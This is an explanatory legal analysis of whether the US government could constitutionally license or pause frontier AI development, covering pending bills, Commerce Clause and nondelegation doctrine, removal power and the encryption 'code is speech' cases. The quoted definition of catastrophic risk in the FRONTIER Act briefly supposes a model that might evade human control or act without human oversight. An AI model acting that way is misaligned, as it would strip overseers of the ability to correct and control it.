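# Constitutional limits on licensing or pausing frontier AI development in the United States

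## What a license or a pause would involve, and how courts would test it

The US Constitution limits the federal government's power to require a license to train or release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or to order developers to stop building them. These models come mainly from a few private companies, so any such rule would affect private research, private property and possibly speech. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The First Amendment restricts laws that abridge speech, the Fifth Amendment requires due process and payment for property that the government takes, and the president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute to give orders to a private company. As of December 2026, Congress has enacted neither a licensing requirement nor a pause (a legal ban on training models above some level). Several pending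 bills come close to one or the other, and the Trump administration has delayed or cut off particular models without new legislation.

Calls for a pause came before much legal analysis of one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, pointed out that this was the letter's only reference to law and that it named no statute authorizing a moratorium. He also found no clear basis for a pause in the president's emergency powers, and concluded that Congress would probably have to write new provisions.

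### How developers make and offer a frontier model

A model begins as a program containing a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During a training run, thousands of chips in a data center pass text, code and images through the program, compare its predictions with the real data and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Developers then refine the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file, the model's architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine) and enough computing power can run the model.

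Lawmakers who want to cover only the largest projects usually set a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of computing operations used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in its July 2026 text and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Engineers estimate that training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, in the data. A model with one trillion weights, all active on every token, would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 10²⁶. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform that many operations in about 29 days.

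A developer can calculate this figure before a run, and an agency can check it without examining the model's output. But compute is only a proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, and the July text lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it.

Most developers keep a finished model's weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, through an app or a connection for other companies' software. They can later change the model, refuse a customer or switch the model off. Other developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight." Once copies have spread, neither the developer nor the government can recall them, so a rule meant to control an open-weight model has to take effect before publication.

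The government could therefore step in at several points: when a developer assembles chips and plans a run, during the run, when the company's own staff start using the finished model, when the company releases it to outsiders, and, for models on company servers, at any time afterward. The July text defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so a company that used a powerful model only for its own research would not be deploying it. Other parts of the bill, however, cover internal use.

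### Five forms of government action

Government action against frontier development could take five main forms.

| Form | What it forbids | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Training license | Starting a training run above a compute threshold without government permission | A new statute that an agency administers |
| Release license | Offering a finished model to others without government permission | A new statute that an agency administers |
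| Statutory pause | Training above a set level anywhere in the country until a fixed date | A new statute that applies directly |
| Order under existing law | Whatever training, release or transfer the order covers | A statute already in force, usually on defense, emergencies or exports |
| Order against one company | The same acts, but only for a developer that the order names | A new or existing statute |

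A license lets safe projects go ahead, but an official has to decide which projects are safe. Much of the constitutional argument over licensing concerns the standard the official applies and how long the decision can take. A statutory pause leaves officials little to decide, but it stops harmless training runs along with dangerous ones. A court reviewing an order under existing law would first ask whether Congress, often decades earlier, granted the power to issue it. An order against a single developer also raises the suspicion that the government is punishing a company it dislikes. These categories can overlap. The Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order, which took two models made by the developer Anthropic offline, rested on existing law and applied to one company.

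### What Congress has before it

As of early December 2026, none of the three leading AI bills is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three bills. The original, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of a revised version on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revision. Hashim and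 colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three and say it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The original version has the most detailed public terms. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), duties would grow with a developer's size. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would have to publish a safety framework and pass an annual independent audit. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed private verifier with continuing access to unredacted records. Although the bill would require licenses for verifiers, developers would not need a permit to train or release a model.

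The bill's power to stop a model lies in its emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by one of three routes. The model might help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commit a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control. Providing information that people could already find elsewhere in similar form does not count.

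A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could no longer rely on an older emergency statute for that purpose.

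Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill contains a full release license, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. In one example of that approach, documented by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. Because such a request is not an order, it falls outside the five forms, and a developer that complies has nothing to appeal.

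The third bill is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. When the three published an outline in November, Jacobs described its emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text goes well beyond emergencies. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external use, require models to meet federal safety standards, and let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

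SAFE is also the first bill to address the pace of development directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. If "inputs" include computing power, as the word suggests, CAISI could also cap the size of training runs, which would bring the draft close to a pause that an agency imposes and adjusts. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

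A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It is the closest proposal in Congress to a statutory pause, though it has no end date. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous (Politico, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*). An earlier bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing, through a Department of Energy program, before models above a compute threshold reach the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

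Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to block than they are now.

### How a challenge would proceed

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (Supreme Court, 1992), plaintiffs must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. A developer that must obtain a license or is ordered to stop easily meets this test. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (Supreme Court, 2014), it can sue before violating the law if it plans to do something arguably protected by the Constitution and faces a credible threat of penalties. Users have more difficulty showing standing, especially when officials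 ask a company to act instead of ordering it to. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (Supreme Court, 2024), social media users and two states complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court held that they lacked standing because they could not adequately trace the removals to the officials or show that the same harm was likely to recur.

A developer would normally combine constitutional claims with statutory ones. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on agency conduct, a court can set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's authority or lacks a reasoned basis. Judges prefer to decide cases on statutory grounds when they can, so a court may resolve a challenge to an order under an old statute without ruling on the Constitution.

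Plaintiffs also choose how much of a law to attack. An as-applied challenge concerns only the plaintiff's own situation, so a university might win the right to publish one research model while the license stayed in force for everyone else. A facial challenge seeks to strike down the whole law. Outside speech cases, the challenger must usually show that the law has no valid applications, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). In speech cases, the challenger need only show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Even under that easier standard, courts must examine the law's full range of applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back challenges to Florida's and Texas's social media laws because the lower courts had not done so. A facial challenge to a release license covering chatbots,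 coding agents and published weights would require a court to examine how the license applied to each.

A lawsuit can take years and a model may be out of date in months, so the ruling on a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks enforcement while the case continues, could matter more than the final judgment. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (Supreme Court, 2008) requires the plaintiff to show likely success, likely irreparable harm, a favorable balance of hardships and consistency with the public interest. A speech claim would make irreparable harm easier to show, since a plurality in *Elrod v. Burns* (Supreme Court, 1976) treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable. In *Winter*, however, the Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because the military's needs outweighed possible harm to whales, and the government would make a similar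 argument against a developer whose model it considered a threat to national security.

An early court ruling against a license requirement or pause might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district courts likely lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The Court left open whether district courts can still set aside an agency rule for everyone.

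An order that lasts 45 or 90 days could expire before an appeals court rules, and courts generally dismiss disputes that have ended. They make an exception when the same party can reasonably expect to face the same action again and the action is too short to litigate fully. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court considered two years too short.

### The three levels of scrutiny

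When a court reaches a claim about individual rights, it often applies one of three tests, which differ in how strong the government's reason must be and how closely the law must fit that reason.

Courts apply rational basis review, the most lenient standard, to ordinary business regulation. A law survives this review if it has a reasonable link to a legitimate purpose. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The rule may have been wasteful, but the legislature could have thought it encouraged eye examinations. The challenger must rule out every conceivable justification, and the government need not produce evidence.

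Intermediate scrutiny applies to many laws that burden speech without regard to its message. Such a law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than needed. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, to keep concerts from disturbing neighbors. The Court upheld the rule even though the city might have had a less restrictive way to control the volume.

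Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law singles out speech for its content. The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. The town of Gilbert, Arizona, let large political signs stay up for months, but signs directing people to a church service had to be small and could stay up for only a few hours. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down these distinctions because directional signs threatened traffic safety and the town's appearance no more than the signs the town favored.

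The test a court would apply to a frontier AI rule depends largely on whether training or releasing a model counts as speech. If it does not, a training license resembles the optician law, and a plausible connection to public safety would be enough to defeat a claim that the license unfairly restricts business. If it does count as speech, there is a good argument for applying intermediate scrutiny to a threshold based only on computing operations, since the threshold does not depend on what a model can discuss. Strict scrutiny would be more likely for a release license that depended on whether a model would explain how to build a weapon. Any permit requirement for speech could also be challenged as a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it occurs.

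## Congress's power over AI training and how much it can delegate

A court would reach those questions about individual rights only if Congress had the power to pass the law. The states hold the general authority to protect public safety, which lawyers call the police power. Congress's main source of power to require a training license or impose a pause is the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Under current case law, the clause very likely covers even a company that trains a model only for its own use. How much of the decision Congress can leave to an agency is less settled.

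### Training as interstate commerce

Under the Commerce Clause, Congress can regulate the channels of interstate commerce, such as highways and fiber-optic cables, the people and goods that move through them, and activities that substantially affect interstate commerce. A company that sells access to a model over the internet uses those channels directly, so a release license raises little difficulty. Regulation is harder to justify when a company trains a model in its own data center, keeps the weights there and lets only its own staff use them. Because that company does not sell access to the model, the government would probably have to show that its activity substantially affects interstate commerce.

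Two Supreme Court cases about crops make it fairly easy to justify federal regulation of AI training under the Commerce Clause. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, planted 23 acres of wheat under a federal program that allotted him 11.1, and he used much of the crop on his own farm. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a penalty against him. It reasoned that farmers who grow wheat for themselves buy less of it, and that if many did so, the price would fall. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court held, 6–3, that Congress could ban marijuana that California patients grew or received free for medical use. The majority asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for believing that such marijuana, taken as a whole, would affect the national market. Justice Antonin Scalia described marijuana grown for personal use as "never more than an instant from the interstate market." He reached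 the same result through the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws that help carry out its listed powers.

An internal AI model fits this reasoning well. A company that trains its own coding model does not need to buy the service from a competitor, just as Filburn did not need to buy wheat. The company can start selling an internal model within days, and a thief can copy the weights and send them abroad. The Trump administration's March 2026 proposal for federal AI legislation calls AI development an "inherently interstate phenomenon." *Constitutional Collision* (2026), by the law firm MBHB, also relies on *Raich*, pointing out that using a model can send data to and from servers and consume bandwidth and electricity, which people trade across state lines. But almost all human activity consumes electricity, and the Supreme Court distrusts arguments that would give Congress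 such broad power.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools. The government had argued that guns lead to violent crime and that crime harms the national economy. The majority replied that, on this theory, it could think of no activity that Congress could not regulate. The statute also lacked a jurisdictional element, which would have required prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce in each case. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, again by 5–4, even though Congress had collected extensive evidence of the economic cost.

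*Lopez* and *Morrison* depended on the kind of activity Congress regulated. Running 100,000 chips for a month to build a valuable product is plainly economic activity, unlike carrying a gun. A developer could still argue that a pause resembles the laws struck down in those cases. If Congress's reason for the pause is that a model might help someone kill thousands of people, the law is about violence, and preventing violence is mainly the states' job. But Congress's motive matters much less than the activity it regulates. In *Heart of Atlanta Motel v. United States* (1964), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on racial discrimination in hotels under the Commerce Clause, although Congress was also trying to right a moral wrong.

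A university that trained a large model for pure research would have a better claim than a company, but would probably still lose. Under *Raich*, Congress can regulate a whole class of activity without exempting members whose own effect on the market is trivial.

The last major limit comes from *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned the federal requirement to buy health insurance. Five justices concluded that the commerce power does not let Congress force people into a market they have stayed out of, though a different majority upheld the penalty for being uninsured because it could be read as a tax. A license requirement or a pause would restrain companies already developing AI, so this limit would not help them. It might help a company that had never built AI if Congress ordered it to develop a defensive model. Congress also could not make state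 police inspect data centers, because *Printz v. United States* (Supreme Court, 1997) bars it from forcing state officials to run a federal program.

### The home-distilling case

The Supreme Court will soon consider a federal ban on private production by people who may never sell anything. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to review a law from the 1860s that forbids distilling spirits at home, Kunzelman (2026) reported in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* for the Associated Press. Violators face up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The challengers are the Hobby Distillers Association and four of its members.

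The case tests Congress's power to tax, together with the Necessary and Proper Clause. Congress taxes spirits as soon as they exist. In 1867, a House committee estimated that distillers were evading the tax on at least seven-eighths of production, and inspectors had found stills in attics and cellars. The government says Congress banned home distilling to move production to places where inspectors could see it.

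Two federal appeals courts disagreed about that defense in April, 11 days apart. For the Fifth Circuit, Judge Jones (2026), in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, reasoned that the ban raises no revenue and even reduces it, because it stops people from making a product the government could tax. She contrasted the ban with a license, which lets distillers work if they follow the rules and pay. She added that, under the government's theory, Congress could outlaw remote work because people might hide taxable activity at home. The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban in *Ream v. Department of the Treasury* (2026). It agreed that the taxing power alone could not support a ban on conduct, according to The Tax Adviser's *Circuit courts split on home distilling ban*, but it found the ban a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax. The court called its judgment "factbound" and relied on the long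 history of evasion.

A federal pause on AI development would rest on the commerce power, which the government no longer uses to defend the federal ban on home distilling. A district court in Fort Worth, Texas, rejected a commerce argument for the ban in 2024, and the government did not appeal that part of the decision. In *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, Somin (2026) welcomed the Fifth Circuit's ruling but considered its significance limited for that reason. John Ream, the Ohio brewpub owner who lost in the Sixth Circuit, asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Raich*. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Justice Department (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) urged the Court to take the Texas case instead, and it did.

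The ruling could still affect AI law through the Necessary and Proper Clause. Sauer and colleagues argue that a law satisfies the clause if it is rationally related, or at most "plainly adapted," to a legitimate end. Jones also asked whether the ban was "plainly adapted" to taxation, but she refused to treat that as a rational basis test. If the Supreme Court requires a closer fit between a law and its end, a challenger could use that standard against any AI law that relies on the clause, such as a ban on internal training that Congress adopted to make its sales controls effective.

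Her contrast between a license and a ban, however, depends on the purpose of a tax. A ban can defeat a tax by eliminating what the government wants to tax, but banning a product is an ordinary way to regulate commerce, as in *Raich*. The government's emphasis on history could be a bigger problem for an AI pause. Sauer and colleagues tell the justices that upholding the distilling ban would not justify bans that lack a similar record of failed enforcement. Congress would presumably want to pause AI before a disaster, when such a record might be thin. *Raich* did not require detailed findings, but hearings on thefts of model weights or accidents with internal models would be a sensible precaution.

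The 2024 district court opinion suggests another precaution, which is to limit an AI law to training on chips that have moved in interstate or foreign commerce. The judge held that Congress can reach local, noncommercial production only as part of a comprehensive scheme for the market, and that federal alcohol law is not comprehensive enough because it does not control how much distilleries make. Dorf on Law's *Growing Wheat or Weed is Economic Activity, and so is Making Booze* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title, and *Raich*, which classed the production of commodities as economic activity, supports that view. But the judge also pointed out that the distilling law, unlike some gun laws, was not limited to equipment whose parts had crossed state lines. Because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, an AI law with such a limit would still cover nearly every frontier model.

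### How much Congress can hand to an agency

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from passing it to someone else. An agency can still make binding rules if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs.

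The Court has struck down federal statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935. *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* concerned a law that let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. Congress had not said when he should impose the ban or what he had to find first. *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned a law that let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, including New York's live poultry trade. Congress had left "fair competition" almost undefined, and trade groups wrote the codes.

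Since then the Court has accepted very broad instructions. It let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulate broadcasters in the "public interest" in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a law telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health," but added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power.

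Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter rule in *Gundy v. United States* (Supreme Court, 2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide how a registration law applied to people who had committed sex offenses before the law passed. Four justices upheld the statute by reading it to require registration as soon as feasible, and Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine in a suitable case. In a dissent that Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas joined, Gorsuch wrote that Congress must make the policy decisions itself but may then ask officials to fill in details, make a rule depend on facts that officials find, or give them tasks that are not legislative. He argued that the current test lets Congress take credit for a popular goal and leave the hard choices to officials voters cannot remove.

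Six years later, opponents of broad delegation lost a major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC decides how much they owe, and the statute sets no maximum. The Supreme Court upheld the system 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The statute requires the FCC to raise what is "sufficient" for the program, which Kagan read as a ceiling as well as a floor, and it describes who should benefit and what kinds of service count. Gorsuch dissented with Thomas and Alito, arguing that Congress had handed over the power to tax. Roberts, who had joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy*, voted with the majority.

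An AI licensing statute might include a short clause barring anyone from training or releasing a "dangerous" model without a license from the Secretary of Commerce. A more detailed clause might require a license for any training run above 10²⁶ operations and make the Secretary grant it within 60 days, unless the Secretary found in writing that the model would pose a catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act defines that term.

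The short clause could survive under current law. "Dangerous" is no vaguer than "public interest," and a court would look to the rest of the statute for its meaning. But the word does not specify how likely the harm must be, whether job losses or political falsehoods count as harm, or whether benefits can outweigh risks. Because the license would control an entire industry, the Secretary would need more guidance under *Whitman*, and the clause does little to set the boundaries that Kagan looked for. The clause would almost certainly fail Gorsuch's test, because the Secretary would make the main policy decision.

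The detailed clause should pass both tests because Congress has chosen the harm and the level of risk, leaving the Secretary to find facts. Any power to change the threshold would be its most vulnerable feature. Congress could tie changes to a specific finding, for example that models below the threshold can now cause the same listed harms. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit the growth of capabilities would need similar guidance on what rate of growth is too fast.

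Several pending bills also rely on private testing organizations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with miners' agreement, set binding hours and wages for their competitors. The fund in *Consumers' Research* also had a private administrator, but the Court upheld the arrangement because the administrator made recommendations and calculations while the FCC kept the final decision. A licensing law would be safer from a constitutional challenge if private testers reported to the Secretary and only the Secretary could block a model.

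### Old statutes and new ones

An agency might try to license AI under an existing law, without waiting for Congress. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices under the amended Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. It might declare that releasing an untested frontier model is unfair and require developers to get its approval first. The main obstacle would be the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for a step of vast economic or political significance.

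*West Virginia v. EPA* (Supreme Court, 2022) is the leading case. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to base emission limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency had almost always used this language to require cleaner equipment or operation at individual plants. In 2015 it issued a rule that would have moved electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Court ruled 6–3 against the EPA because it was claiming a transformative new power under an old and rarely used provision, and Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress uses broad language so that expert agencies can respond to problems legislators did not foresee. In her view, the majority had replaced the ordinary meaning of the statute with a special rule against big regulations.

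An FTC license for frontier models would share nearly every feature that troubled the majority. The power would be new, the statute is more than a century old, and the license would control a major industry. The failure of several AI licensing bills would further weaken the FTC's case, since a court could infer that Congress had considered the power and withheld it. The administration's March 2026 proposal would rely on existing regulators rather than create a new AI rulemaking body, but according to MBHB, those regulators could face the same challenge without new authority from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) also concludes that a licensing system for AI would need new legislation.

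Courts would also defer less to the FTC than they would have before 2024. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (Supreme Court, 1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, especially if it is consistent and well reasoned, but they do not have to follow it. The FTC would therefore have to persuade a court that the best reading of the 1914 law allows it to license AI, as well as show clear authorization for such a large step.

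A new statute could avoid both problems by stating that the Secretary may license training runs above a specified threshold. Whether Congress had granted the power would no longer be a major question, and a court would have little ambiguity to resolve. *Loper Bright* also allows Congress to give an agency discretion expressly, for example by letting it define a technical term. The court then checks that the agency has stayed within the limits Congress set. The problems would return if the agency later claimed more power than the statute gave it. A Secretary with power over releases could not safely claim power over training, and the power to license models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would not authorize rules for small models on personal computers.

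Courts may apply the major questions doctrine less strictly when an old law concerns national security. Concurring in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the Supreme Court had not used the doctrine in national security or foreign policy cases, where Congress usually means to give presidents flexibility. Other justices are less willing to make that exception, and three of them relied on the doctrine when the Court held in 2026 that an emergency economic statute did not authorize tariffs. An administration that wanted to stop a model without new legislation would still have a stronger case under a defense or export law than under a consumer protection law.

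### The regulator's procedures and its head

A clear statute would still leave the regulator's decisions open to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act. For most rules, the agency must publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones. It must also explain its choice in light of the evidence. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An AI regulator that used compute to decide which models needed a license would have to address evidence that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

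A developer would apply for a training license before the model exists, so the regulator would have to predict the model's abilities from smaller models, the planned compute and the developer's security plans. Courts tolerate such predictions if the agency is candid about the uncertainty. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's working assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, and said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

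An agency may find it harder to act quickly than to explain its decisions well. Major rules often take more than a year, and Mark and Scher think the largest obstacle to a licensing system is that agencies move slowly compared with AI progress. The Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause," but courts read that exception narrowly. Congress could allow temporary rules that take effect at once and expire unless the agency completes the normal process. A developer's ability to challenge a license denial would also depend on who held the licensing power. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the president is not an "agency" under the act, so a developer could not use the act to challenge a denial if a statute assigned that decision to the president personally.

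Congress might also want to keep licensing decisions away from the White House, since a president could favor one company or punish another. It long shielded agency decisions this way by creating commissions whose members the president could fire only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but overruled what was left of that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The Court sided 6–3 with President Trump, who had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in 2025 without claiming misconduct. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties. He reasoned that because the Constitution gives this power to the president, the president must be able to fire the people who use it.

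A regulator that could grant, refuse and revoke AI licenses would almost certainly fall under the *Slaughter* ruling. The Court left open the Federal Reserve's position because of its special history, and on the same day it found that Trump had failed to let a Fed official argue her case before he fired her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. An AI agency has no comparable history. The Court also distinguished agencies that enforce the law from bodies that only investigate and inform, so Congress might be able to protect from removal the head of an office that tested models and published the results but could not block a release. *Slaughter* would have little effect on the three leading bills in Congress, since each puts its regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can already fire.

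Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that dozens of agencies had used such protections for generations and that Congress would not have created many of those agencies without independence. Gorsuch agreed with the majority but raised a similar concern, writing that Congress had given independent agencies broad power to make law and that the president could now control how they used it. He asked, "And what, if anything, will this Court do about it?" If the Court responds by reviving the nondelegation doctrine, the short clause about "dangerous" models would be an obvious target.

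Congress can limit favoritism without a removal shield by requiring fixed criteria, written findings and deadlines, which would give a rejected developer specific grounds to sue. If Congress added a shield anyway, a court would probably strike down only the shield, as the Supreme Court did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), leaving the licensing power under the president's control. If Congress preferred no licensing to politically controlled licensing, it could provide that the whole scheme ends if the shield is struck down. A plurality in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (Supreme Court, 2020) said that courts should ordinarily follow such clauses.

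## The cryptography cases and when computer code counts as speech

In the 1990s the federal government required something close to a release license for encryption software. Anyone who wanted to post an encryption program on the internet first needed permission from the State Department or, from the end of 1996, the Commerce Department. An engineer and two academics sued, and their cases, along with a later one about copying DVDs, gave rise to the slogan "code is speech." The courts' rulings were much narrower than the common summary that all computer code is protected speech. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that the First Amendment does not apply to purely functional code. The losing side has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

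The dispute is about coverage, or whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all. A price-fixing agreement consists of words, but the First Amendment does not cover it, so courts do not ask whether antitrust law is narrowly tailored. The government can still restrict covered speech if it satisfies the applicable level of scrutiny. Coverage would therefore largely determine which test an AI release license had to pass.

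### Encryption software as an export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies feared losing access to foreign communications, and the State Department kept encryption software on the US Munitions List, which also includes tanks and missiles and whose items required a license to export. The government treated posting a program online as an export because foreigners could download it. In 1996, President Bill Clinton moved the licensing of most civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which did not require a license for printed code. Clinton wrote in his order that the government controlled encryption programs for their "functional capacity," whatever information they might also convey.

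In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the code for several encryption methods. The department replied that he could export the book freely but would need a license for a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn called this irrational, since a typist could recreate the disk from the book. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1996), the federal district court in Washington, D.C., assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the disk, but upheld the rule under intermediate scrutiny. The judge accepted that the government was regulating how easily people abroad could use the code, and was not trying to suppress ideas about cryptography. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed, without ruling on the speech claim.

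Later cases depended more on the form of the code. Source code is what a programmer writes, in a language such as C or Python that trained people can read. Another program, usually a compiler, translates it into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out. Object code is a long string of ones and zeros that few people can learn much from reading.

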